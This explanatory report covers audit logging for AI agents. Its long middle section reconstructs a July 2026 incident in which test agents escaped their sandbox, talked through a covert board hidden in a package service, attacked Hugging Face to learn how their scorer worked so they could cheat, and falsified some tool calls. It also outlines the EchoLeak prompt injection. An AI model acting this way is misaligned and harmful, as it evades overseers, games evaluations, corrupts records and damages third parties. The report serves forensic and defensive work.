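# Audit logs of AI agents in routine operation and in emergencies

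## What is an audit log of an AI agent, and when is it good enough for an investigation?

An audit log is a chronological record of activity in a computer system, kept so that someone who was not operating the system at the time can later establish who did what and when. It is also called an audit trail, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines both terms in its glossary. In one NIST definition, an *audit log* is a record "providing documentary evidence of specific events"; an *audit trail* must also be sufficient to reconstruct the events around an operation. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, treats the terms as synonyms and says the trail should be independently verifiable.

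An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request by the model to run a command, query a service or change something outside itself. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, finds the tool calls in its output, and carries them out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) counts all the code that runs between one model call and the next as part of the harness, and argues that audit evidence is created or lost there.

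Re-running an ordinary program on the same input usually reproduces its behaviour, but this is unreliable for AI agents. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points out that a replay may go differently because the model's choice of words is partly random, the documents it searches have changed, or the company that serves the model has updated it without notice. An investigator therefore depends heavily on records made at the time, as did the three parties who reconstructed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

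### One tool call and the records it leaves

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces how a typical agent handles a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The user's message arrives at a gateway, the part of the harness that checks who may talk to the agent, which can log the sender, the channel and the time. The harness then builds the model's input from the message, the session history, stored memories (such as the user's home town) and descriptions of the available tools. Only the harness and the server that runs the model hold this assembled input, and unless someone logs it, it usually disappears when the request ends. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank it the second fastest to disappear of nine layers of evidence, after the working memory of the AI chips.

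The model's output may contain a chain of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts or answers), followed by a request to call the weather tool for a certain town and week. Whoever serves the model can log the input, the output and the exact model version. The harness reads the request, checks whether the agent has permission, and runs the tool. It can record the tool's name, the arguments, any approval, the time and the result. The operating system of the machine running the tool can log the process, the network connection and the changed file. The weather service has its own access log, which lists the call under an account key and an internet address but usually does not show which agent or user was behind it.

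The forecast goes back to the harness, which adds it to the list of messages and calls the model again. This repeats until the spreadsheet is full, and then the user gets a closing message. Pirch and colleagues note that how much else the user sees depends on the gateway, the channel and the verbosity setting.

The harness's record covers more than any of the others, but it doesn't show everything a tool does. A script that returns "done" may also have changed three other files, and only the machine's own log would show it. Investigators may also lack access to some of the records. Dehghantanha and Homayoun imagine a financial firm whose assistant, bought from an outside provider, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the prompts, logs and tool calls, while the provider has the model and its training data. A regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs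 and whatever the firm hands over, and may find that the provider has since replaced the model.

### Audit log, transcript, telemetry

The transcript is the record of one agent's run, including its instructions, reasoning, tool calls and results. The harness writes and edits it largely so that the agent can keep working. When an agent goes back to an earlier state, the harness removes the abandoned steps, which may be the ones an investigator wants.

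Compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the model's input with a summary, can also mislead an investigator and is harder to notice. Shah and Kathrotia cite a set of tests in which such summaries kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set. The full transcript may survive elsewhere and contain the user's instruction never to touch the production database, but that instruction may have been missing from the model's input when the agent touched it.

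Telemetry consists of measurements and events from the machines, networks and services on which agents run. Monitoring software records it for the people who keep those systems running. It covers side effects that a transcript misses, but it rarely contains the reasons for an action or the name of the agent that took it. Attackers can also manipulate it. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry, which led agents that managed IT systems to compromise their own clusters.

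An audit log may contain, or point to, both of these, but it differs in its intended reader, who was not there and may have reason to distrust those who were. Shah and Kathrotia therefore want the harness to write the log, never the model, which may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also want the log kept in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

Many agent systems have only a debugging log, which is poorly suited to an investigation. Developers use it to find faults, and because faults recur, they lose little by logging one request in a hundred and overwriting the oldest entries when the disk fills up. An investigation concerns a particular event, which may well be among the requests that were not logged. Debugging logs also often lack the fields an investigation needs. Shah and Kathrotia report on a study that replayed existing agent logs through an automatic rule checker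 and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without this information, a checker can apply a rule such as "no deletion without prior approval" only by flagging every deletion, and the checker in the study flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia also ran an experiment with 240 simulated runs, half of them containing an injected fault. In the faulty runs, their analysis found the step where the fault began 16.7% of the time using only a log of tool calls, 10.8% using conventional tracing, and 98.3% using their own detailed records. The last figure may be inflated, since the injected faults were of the kinds their records were designed to catch. The low figures for ordinary logs are more informative, although the same choice of faults lowers them.

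### Three levels of logging

Logs vary in how much they contain. This report divides the range into three levels, using working labels that no standard defines. Each level includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | What the log holds | The weather request at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Who acted, on what, when and with what outcome | Agent 7, acting for user 31, called the weather tool at 09:14; the call succeeded |
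| Content | Also the text of messages and the arguments and results of tool calls | The town, the dates, the forecast that came back, the cells written |
| Forensic | Also the model's full input and reasoning, telemetry, snapshots of system state and a stop on deletion | The stored memory that supplied the town, the chain of thought, the machine's network events, the spreadsheet before and after |

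Kubernetes, the widely used open-source software for running programs across a cluster of machines, is a precedent for logging at several levels at once, depending on what an action involves. Its documentation page *Auditing* lists four audit levels. The None level records nothing. Metadata records the requesting user, the time, the resource and the action. Request adds the body of the request, and RequestResponse also adds the body of the answer. An administrator writes a list of rules, and the first rule that matches an event sets its level. The sample policy logs changes to pods (the units in which programs run) at the RequestResponse level, but logs operations on secrets, such as passwords and keys, only at the Metadata level. If the administrator supplies no policy, Kubernetes logs no audit events.

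The Kubernetes level Metadata corresponds to the metadata level here, and RequestResponse corresponds roughly to the content level. The intermediate level, Request, suits agents poorly because it omits responses. Much of what goes wrong with an agent starts in a response, when a web page or email that the agent fetches contains instructions planted by an attacker (a prompt injection). Kubernetes has no counterpart to the forensic level, because a conventional server has no chain of thought to record.

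### Five tests of forensic quality

A detailed log can still be useless as evidence. To be of forensic quality, it must pass five tests: completeness, integrity, attribution, reliable order in time, and preservation. Similar lists existed before AI agents. According to Forensics Wiki's *Digital evidence*, computer evidence must be admissible, authentic, complete, reliable and believable. The closest list for agents, in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), covers whether an auditor can recover the actions, see the surrounding phases of the run, check the actions against policy, assign responsibility and trust the record. It doesn't list clocks and retention periods separately, which is a reason to add them.

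A log is complete if every action that matters has an entry and each entry has the fields an investigator will need. Nian and colleagues describe a typical failure, in which the log shows that an agent queried a database but lacks the query and the data that came back. They also prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field, and no relevant entry contains it, then whether the agent kept the rule is undecidable from that log, however many events the log holds.

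*HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording at five points that an agent cannot avoid if it is to act: calls to the model, calls to tools, messages to other agents, writes to memory and the delegation of tasks. Even then, entries can be lost on the way to storage. When Kubernetes sends events to an outside service, by default it holds up to 10,000 of them in a buffer and drops new events when the buffer is full. A stricter mode makes a request fail if Kubernetes cannot log its arrival, which keeps the log complete but causes an outage whenever logging breaks.

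Integrity means that nobody has altered the entries since they were recorded, or that any alterations are detectable. It fails when an agent with write access to its own log directory deletes the lines about a failed login. Engineers have good tools for protecting integrity, such as hash chains, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the previous one. But Sardianos and colleagues stress that proof of integrity does not prove completeness, since an unaltered log may still lack an event that nobody recorded.

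Researchers disagree about how far to trust the recording software itself. Shah and Kathrotia assume that the harness is sound and that the operator does not rewrite the log store. Sardianos and colleagues assume that part of the logging system may collude with the agents under investigation. Shah and Kathrotia's assumptions are often enough for a company looking into its own agent's mistake, but they are much harder to defend when a regulator is investigating that company.

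Attribution has to identify both an agent and a responsible person. In an example from Nian and colleagues, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service, and the log names only B. The full chain runs from user to agent to add-on to tool to service, sometimes with a human approval. Even the full chain may not show who caused the harm. Sardianos and colleagues describe "attribution laundering", in which an act is spread over interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. Legal responsibility is also a separate question from technical attribution, as Shah and Kathrotia say.

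Events are harder to put in order when their records come from several machines, because the machines' clocks may disagree. If two clocks differ by two seconds, an approval given just after a payment can appear before it in the merged log, making a breach of the rules look like compliance.

Preservation fails if the system deletes a log after 30 days and the investigator asks for it on day 31. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002), from the internet's standards body, recommends collecting the most short-lived evidence first. For agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a verifiable link preserved between the observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration and stored documents behind it. Without that link, an investigator who tests the model a month later has to assume that it is still the same one.

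### Human override and the emergency period

Logs have to record what people do as well as what agents do. In a human override, a person pauses, stops, restricts or takes over agents. A pause halts the agents but keeps their state so they can resume. A stop ends the run, and anything held only in working memory is likely to be lost. A restriction leaves the agents running with fewer tools, accounts or network connections. In a takeover, a person continues the work, sometimes through the agent's own accounts.

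An investigator who does not know that a human overrode the agent can easily misread the log. A string of failed tool calls may be due to a fault, or to an engineer revoking a password ten minutes earlier. After a human takes over, entries under the agent's name may record the human's actions. Trade guidance covers this only briefly. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of information security, mentions human intervention once, at the end of an item that also covers tool calls, handoffs and errors. Sardianos and colleagues go further and require the system to record every intervention that its own alarms trigger.

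The emergency period runs from the declaration of an emergency until someone formally restores normal operation. Both are human decisions, so the log needs to record who made each one and when. The incident may have begun well before the declaration.

### What an investigator asks

An investigator who knows who did what, and when, still needs to find out why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators treat an accident as the end of a chain of causes. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors are the agent's training data and methods, its standing instructions (the system prompt) and the code around the model. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. "Cognitive errors" are observable flaws in the agent's behaviour, such as overlooking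 or misunderstanding an input, choosing badly or carrying out a choice incorrectly. Despite the term, the framework does not claim that agents have human-like minds.

The framework also matches records to the questions they help answer. The system prompt and the logs of the surrounding code help show what the system was, and user prompts, fetched web pages and details of the tools help show what it encountered. Of the records in an activity log, only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and basic metadata such as timestamps help answer all three groups of questions. A metadata-level log therefore helps an investigator follow the whole incident but gives them little to explain the agent's choices with.

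Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant give away confidential data without any action by the user, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public accounts show that the code around the model failed to filter the email and catch the outgoing data, but not whether the model mistook the attacker's commands for a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These two failures need different fixes. To tell them apart, Ezell and colleagues would want the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the chain of thought, and the records of what Microsoft changed afterwards.

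Even an agent's chain of thought may not show why it acted, because, as Ezell and colleagues concede, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action. Sardianos and colleagues treat an agent's account of itself as evidence that needs explaining, not as testimony. Another obstacle is practical. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) write in *LEDGER* that tools that display every event of a run still leave the reviewer to work out which events matter for a given conclusion.

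## What did the logs show, and what was missing, after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which nobody had told them to do. The test, ExploitGym, consisted of 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and attacked Hugging Face largely to gather material for cheating. Three parties later reconstructed the events from different records. Their accounts overlap, so comparing them shows what each set of records could establish and what it left out.

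### From a note in May to the attribution on July 20

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 covers events from well before July. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments with little or no internet access, and installed software from an internal package service, OpenAI's own copy of the product Artifactory. On May 12 an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note in the package service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them a shared account on the service. By May 26 agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the service, and around that time an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using it as a message board and going online without permission.

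On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the package service. The next day, a security monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a machine probes others to see which of their services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The second alert came after the agents' traffic brought the package service down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken over the service. OpenAI replaced the service and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand the significance of agents talking to each other.

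By the evening of July 8, agents had set up a new board on the replacement service. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents that used it by July 13, about 700 of which joined the attack. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Early on July 11 agents began extracting data from Hugging Face's servers, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. By the next day they had administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. A large share of the agents stopped running at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

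Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then the company knew that an autonomous system of agents had attacked it, but not which model the agents used. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a third alert, about unusual requests to the systems that manage accounts and permissions. While investigating it on July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside provider. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the intrusion into its systems, and that it had come across the address of OpenAI's package service in its own investigation. The two companies now had good reason to think they were investigating the same event.

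The detection delay is the time between an event and the moment someone recognises that it needs investigation. Here it was nine days from the first theft of Hugging Face data to the attribution, or 69 days if measured from the first note in May.

### Three reconstructions from different records

Hugging Face had its own platform logs, but it built its timeline of the attack mainly from a log on someone else's machine. The agents had used a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud service Modal as a base for the attack. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox while it was fighting off the intrusion, according to a company summary quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, and matched them to its own records. The agents had encrypted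 many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most of these with the help of an AI model.

Willison (2026), a software developer, called the full timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, extremely detailed. It covers 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the last action came after the security team had cut network access. The detail was partly luck, because Hugging Face did not control the sandbox. If the agents had wiped it, the company would have had little more than its own records.

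OpenAI reconstructed the events from records of its package service, web gateway and monitoring tools, and from the agents' transcripts. Its timeline begins on April 20, with the first file an agent is known to have written to the package service. Of the three reconstructions, only OpenAI's covers the spring in any detail, or the days from July 14 to 19, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but OpenAI was investigating itself and had an interest in the result.

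Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and took no payment. They had a dump of about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files that agents had split up to send to each other. The entries came to over 70,000 messages and files when reassembled. They also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw chains of thought. OpenAI set the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

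| Reconstruction | Main records | Period | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier | Agents' logs from an outside sandbox, matched to Hugging Face's platform logs | July 9 to 13 | None of the agents' reasoning |
| OpenAI | Its own infrastructure records and transcripts | April 20 to late July | The company was investigating itself |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 | No times for single actions |

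The accounts agree closely on the main steps. Wijk and colleagues put the discovery of the credentials at around 09:40 on July 10, the first data from Hugging Face's servers at around 04:40 on July 11, and the first commands on those servers at around 16:00 the same day. OpenAI's times are 09:41, 04:38 and 16:07. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the outside investigators used OpenAI's data and took some technical details from the two companies' timelines.

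The three timelines disagree in places. OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 valid credentials at 09:41 on July 10, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. OpenAI dates the first write to the new message board to 16:01 on July 8, but Wijk and colleagues date the board's beginning to about 23:00. They probably define the beginning differently, since Wijk and colleagues say the founding agent discovered that it could create entries about seven hours before it wrote one meant for other agents. Hugging Face's first recovered action on the outside sandbox is six hours earlier than the first command OpenAI records there, perhaps because Hugging Face also counted ordinary submissions to the program running on it. Anyone who merged the timelines without noticing these differences would get the sequence of events wrong.

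The two accounts also disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, which could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, inferred that they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues read the chains of thought and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many were already sure that their task had no legitimate solution and had worked out how to produce the expected answers. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained the wrong way, but OpenAI ran no such check.

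OpenAI also had the transcripts, but described the attack in its report as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The five customer datasets that the agents opened fit either explanation, because their names suggest that they contained both challenges and solutions. I put more weight on the chains of thought, but with some caution, because AI agents did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues. Which explanation is right matters for prevention, because locking away the solutions does little to stop an agent that already has them.

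Other findings also depended on forensic-level records. The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. To investigate the cause, OpenAI compared the message board with its test results. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of all 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board.

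### How complete were the transcripts?

The outside investigators almost published based on a much less complete set of transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Wijk and colleagues tested this set by picking random messages from the board and looking in the set for the agents that had written them. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity.

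OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to 13 that mentioned the message board by its location. It found 1,196, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified some of the records only when they had this larger set. In the first search, OpenAI had looked for the intrusion as it then understood it, so it was likely to miss anything it did not yet know about.

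To test the final set, they drew 100 messages at random. They found the exact tool call that wrote the message for 93 of them, found only the agent for another six, and could not trace the last one at all. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts, with parts missing, recorded only a bit over 90% of it. Because the sample was small, the true share of messages traceable to an exact tool call could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%.

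Container resets caused part of the loss. A container is the isolated environment in which an agent's commands run. A reset returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. After a reset, one agent found its own messages and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. By a separate estimate, resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they had found the board. Some transcripts also broke off early, and one agent's automatic script was still posting about three and a half hours after its transcript ended.

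These percentages describe activity on the message board, because the board was the only independent list the investigators could check the transcripts against. They do not measure how much of the agents' activity elsewhere the set contains. An agent that took part in the attack without using the board would be in neither source.

The transcripts also do not explain the mass stop at 01:30 on July 12, which ended the runs of all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the agents, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of budget together. The transcripts do not show whether a person, an automatic limit or a fault was responsible. To find out whether human action limited the damage, an investigator would need a record from the system that started and stopped the runs.

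### Estimated times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between, and a run could last for days. Shah and Kathrotia report the same gap in ordinary agent logs. OpenAI said it could not recover the missing times with the time and computing power available.

Wijk and colleagues therefore estimated the time of each entry. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by asking its machine for the date or receiving a web page with a timestamp, and spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw the time *t*₁ and then, *n* entries later, *t*₂, the *k*-th entry after the first sighting gets the time *t*₁ + (*k*/*n*)(*t*₂ − *t*₁). The method assumes that every step took equally long, so a single command that ran for an hour makes the estimated times of the entries around it inaccurate.

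They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so this test mostly covers stretches where estimating is easy. Errors were much larger in sparse stretches, and the largest was about nine hours. OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions as a check. For ten of them, the agent had seen a clock, and the times were right to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates and were right to within a few minutes.

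That is good enough to establish the broad sequence of events. The first data taken from Hugging Face's servers and the first commands run on them were eleven and a half hours apart, and entries on the message board had proper timestamps. But it is often not good enough to tell whether an agent copied a technique from another or found it independently, because agents picked up each other's discoveries within minutes. The investigators distrust one result, an event that appeared to happen before the message board existed.

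Many of the clock sightings came from internet access that the agents were not supposed to have. Had the sandbox worked as intended, there would have been fewer known times to work from. (There would also have been less to investigate.)

### Who wrote what, and had anyone changed it?

Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same account on the package service, so nobody could tell agents apart in its access log. On the board, agents chose their own names and anyone could post under any name. At first Wijk and colleagues did not know whether a name referred to one agent or several. Once they had the larger set of transcripts, they could match almost any message to its writer, and they found the names mostly reliable. The agents ran into the same problem on July 13, when one accidentally impersonated another. By the end of that day, at least 19 had published cryptographic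 keys and signed 429 messages to prove who they were.

Hugging Face was in a worse position to identify the attacker. The agents used stolen credentials, so an access log would show the accounts of real users who had nothing to do with the attack. By July 16, Hugging Face had not been able to trace the attack to OpenAI from its own records. The attribution came four days later, when the two companies could compare findings.

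The weakest point of the message-board evidence is that agents may have altered it. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to the cluster of machines that ran the package service, and they could probably have edited or deleted entries. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have changed much, because they saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never succeed, and because the agents had little reason to do so. But Wijk's team had no transcripts from July 14 to 19, when success would have been easiest, and does not rule out tampering. A copy taken on July 13 would have avoided most of this doubt, but OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to copy.

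About 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified tool calls, all of them small tests. Subtler falsification would be harder to find, and the investigators concede that they may have missed some. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries, which Wijk and colleagues found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. OpenAI may have meant a different set of logs, or only changes to entries already written, which the outside investigators did not find either. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither document resolves the discrepancy.

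The agents apparently did not try to disguise their reasoning, and a search for doctored reasoning found none. They wanted to fool an automated scorer and, for reasons nobody has established, seem to have assumed that it would not read their chains of thought. In this incident, the chain of thought was therefore more trustworthy than the accompanying list of actions. That may not hold for agents that expect someone to read their reasoning.

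The outside investigators also had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had handed over the transcripts unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction. They were therefore assuming that the operator had not altered its own logs, an assumption that Shah and Kathrotia also make but Sardianos and colleagues refuse to make.

OpenAI kept the first package service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5, but the replacement started empty, and the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch. OpenAI is therefore the only source for how the message board began in May and June. OpenAI also locked away the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. That was a sensible precaution, and the model still exists, but the investigators could not run it to test their explanations of its behaviour.

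### The message channel nobody was logging

The agents communicated through a service that OpenAI maintained for installing software. They wrote messages into folder names, which the service kept, and OpenAI could still copy them on July 20. Posting a message also usually took a tool call, which the agent's transcript recorded. OpenAI had records of the messages in both places, but no system that recognised them as a conversation. The case therefore only partly supports logging every shared service as though agents might use it to communicate.

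A weekly look at a random sample of entries in the package service would probably have raised questions, even without a theory of agent communication. The copied part of the service held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million belonged to the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that less than 5% of the rest looked like ordinary use of the service. Most of the rest came from agents trying to cheat on cyber tasks.

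A list of channels to log would also have been incomplete. The first board that agents used in July was in a different part of the package service from the main one, and others appeared in unexpected places such as the property fields of stored files. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package service. Agents also exchanged files outside the package service, through an external provider and through datasets on Hugging Face, where OpenAI had no service log.

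Recording every tool call with its arguments is more promising, because an agent has to make a tool call whichever channel it picks. However, a script that an agent leaves running can keep posting without further tool calls, as one did for hours in this case, and only the records of the machine or the network would show it. Complete transcripts also have to be searchable together. A folder with a strange name means little in one transcript, but the same name in a thousand transcripts of agents that are supposed to be isolated is plain evidence of contact.

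### Why the alerts came from the machines

All three alerts at OpenAI came from infrastructure monitoring, which detected a port sweep, a failed service and odd requests about permissions. Hugging Face also discovered the intrusion through security telemetry, which an AI model had sorted. None of these first signals came from the agents' transcripts, although the agents described their plans there in plain words.

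The transcripts raised no alarm largely because nothing was checking them for misbehavior by agents, so the attack isn't evidence that telemetry reveals it better. OpenAI monitored chains of thought at the time, but mainly where its staff used agents for coding, and much less in research runs such as these. When OpenAI later searched millions of old runs it had stored, it found that cheating and probing of the surrounding systems had been increasing during the training that produced the main model.

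Telemetry also raised alerts late, because it registers side effects, and an agent can do a lot before it causes one that stands out. The alert of June 27 came 46 days after the first note on the board, and the alert of July 19 came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned. But OpenAI tested the claim on a known incident, after using hindsight to improve its methods. It also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters because people would soon stop reading the alerts if the monitor also paged them about hundreds of harmless runs a day.

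An earlier alert would not necessarily have changed the outcome. On June 27 the monitoring worked, and the responders correctly identified both the ExploitGym run and the message board, but they let the run continue. An internal team had seen much the same thing in May, but the leaders who approved or oversaw the July response did not know what that team had found. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

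## What should be recorded in routine operation?

The investigators of the July 2026 attack had to estimate when most actions took place, and nobody could tell apart the agents that shared an account on OpenAI's package service. The time of each action and the agent that took it would have been easy to record at the time, but could not be recorded later. Routine logs therefore need to include such details for every run, because nobody knows in advance which runs will matter.

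Suppose an office worker, user 31, asks agent A to order 20 headsets. Agent A passes the task to agent B, a sub-agent (an agent that takes its task from another agent) with access to online shops. Agent B buys the headsets from seller X. A week later, the accounts department notices that seller X is not an approved supplier and wants to know what went wrong.

### A minimum record in ten fields

| Field | Question it helps answer | Entry for the order |
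|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | Which agent acted, and in which run? | Agent B, session 2 |
| Delegator | For whom did it act? | Agent A, for user 31 |
| Model and configuration version | What was the system at that moment? | Model build of 3 September, configuration 14 |
| Action | What did it do? | Called the ordering tool |
| Target | To what or to whom? | Seller X, order 5521 |
| Outcome | Did it work? | Seller accepted the order |
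| Time | When did it start and end? | 10:03:31 to 10:03:32 UTC |
| Parent event | What led directly to it? | A's handover to B at 10:02:40 |
| Permission decision | Who or what allowed it, and under which rule? | Spending rule 12, version 3, at 10:03:30 |
| Reference to content | Where is the text of the messages and tool calls? | Content store, item 90417 |

The delegator field should name both the agent that handed over the task and the person at the start of the delegation chain. If it named only the agent, an investigator would have to trace the person through that agent's log, which may be incomplete or belong to another company.

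The model that responds is not always the one the harness requested. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has a separate field for each in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. The configuration (the system prompt, tools and permissions) seldom changes during a run, so the harness can record it once, at the start. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) recommends an opening record that lists the enabled tools and includes a fingerprint of the configuration (a short code computed from its text). A fingerprint shows that the configuration changed but not how, so the operator also has to keep the old versions.

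The permission decision needs its own log entry, written before the action. Sharif added this point in the August 2026 version, because a log written afterwards cannot prove that any check took place before the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record of the decision before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another record with the result. After a crash, a permission without a result also points to an action that the crash may have interrupted.

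However, Sharif uses the same outcome field in both records. In the earlier record, "success" means that the agent had permission, while in the later one it means that the action worked. A search of the log for successful payments will therefore also return payments that were permitted but failed. Separate fields for permission and outcome avoid this.

### Four published formats

Four published formats come close to such a record, but none requires all ten fields. Sharif's is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) is another. Both drafts are proposals by individuals, not adopted standards. A draft lapses after six months unless a new version replaces it, and the IETF asks people to cite drafts only as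 work in progress. The IETF's tracker listed no route to publication for Sharif's first version, from March 2026. The February 2026 version of *Verifiable Agent Conversations* was due to expire on 28 August.

OpenTelemetry labels its conventions "Development", so the fields may still change. It has since moved them to their own repository, where they were still in development in August 2026, according to TrueFoundry, a software vendor. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* is also a draft. It describes the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, which checks agents' actions against rules and records the decisions.

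The table below covers OpenTelemetry's conventions for model and tool calls, but not its separate conventions for agents. The Microsoft column combines a basic entry with a more detailed one for multi-agent systems.

| Field | Sharif | Birkholz and colleagues | OpenTelemetry | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Required | Name of the software, optional | None | Required |
| Session | Required | Required | If available | Optional |
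| Person who delegated the task | None | None | None | Approver only, optional |
| Model | Optional | Required | Requested model if available, responding model recommended | None |
| Action | Required | Required | Required, but tool name only recommended | Required |
| Target | Tool's server, optional | Within the tool's input | Within the tool's arguments, off by default | Optional |
| Outcome | Required | Tool's output required | Type of error, if any | Optional |
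| Time | Required | Optional | Built in | Required |
| Parent event | Preceding record in the session | Optional | Built in | Optional |
| Permission decision | Required in some cases | None | None | Required in the basic entry |
| Content | Forbidden, fingerprints instead | Required for tool calls | Off by default | Fingerprint of arguments, optional |

The most serious gap they share is that they don't record the person who delegated the task. Birkholz and colleagues label an instruction to an agent as a "user" message whether it comes from a human or from another agent. In agent B's record, agent A's handover would therefore look like an order from an employee, and an investigator might blame user 31 for it.

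The two Internet-Drafts disagree about whether an audit log should contain raw inputs and outputs. Sharif bans them from the log and puts any text that is needed in a separate store, linked by the record's identifier. Birkholz and colleagues require the full input and output of every tool call. But they make timestamps optional on every entry, along with the identifier that links a result to its call, perhaps to accommodate the existing logs of many different agents. They do so even though they say that most of the 11 legal and industry frameworks they reviewed require timestamps. A file that follows their format can therefore lack timestamps, the same fault that forced the July investigators to estimate times. The two drafts would work better together, with Sharif's records as an index to conversations stored in the other format.

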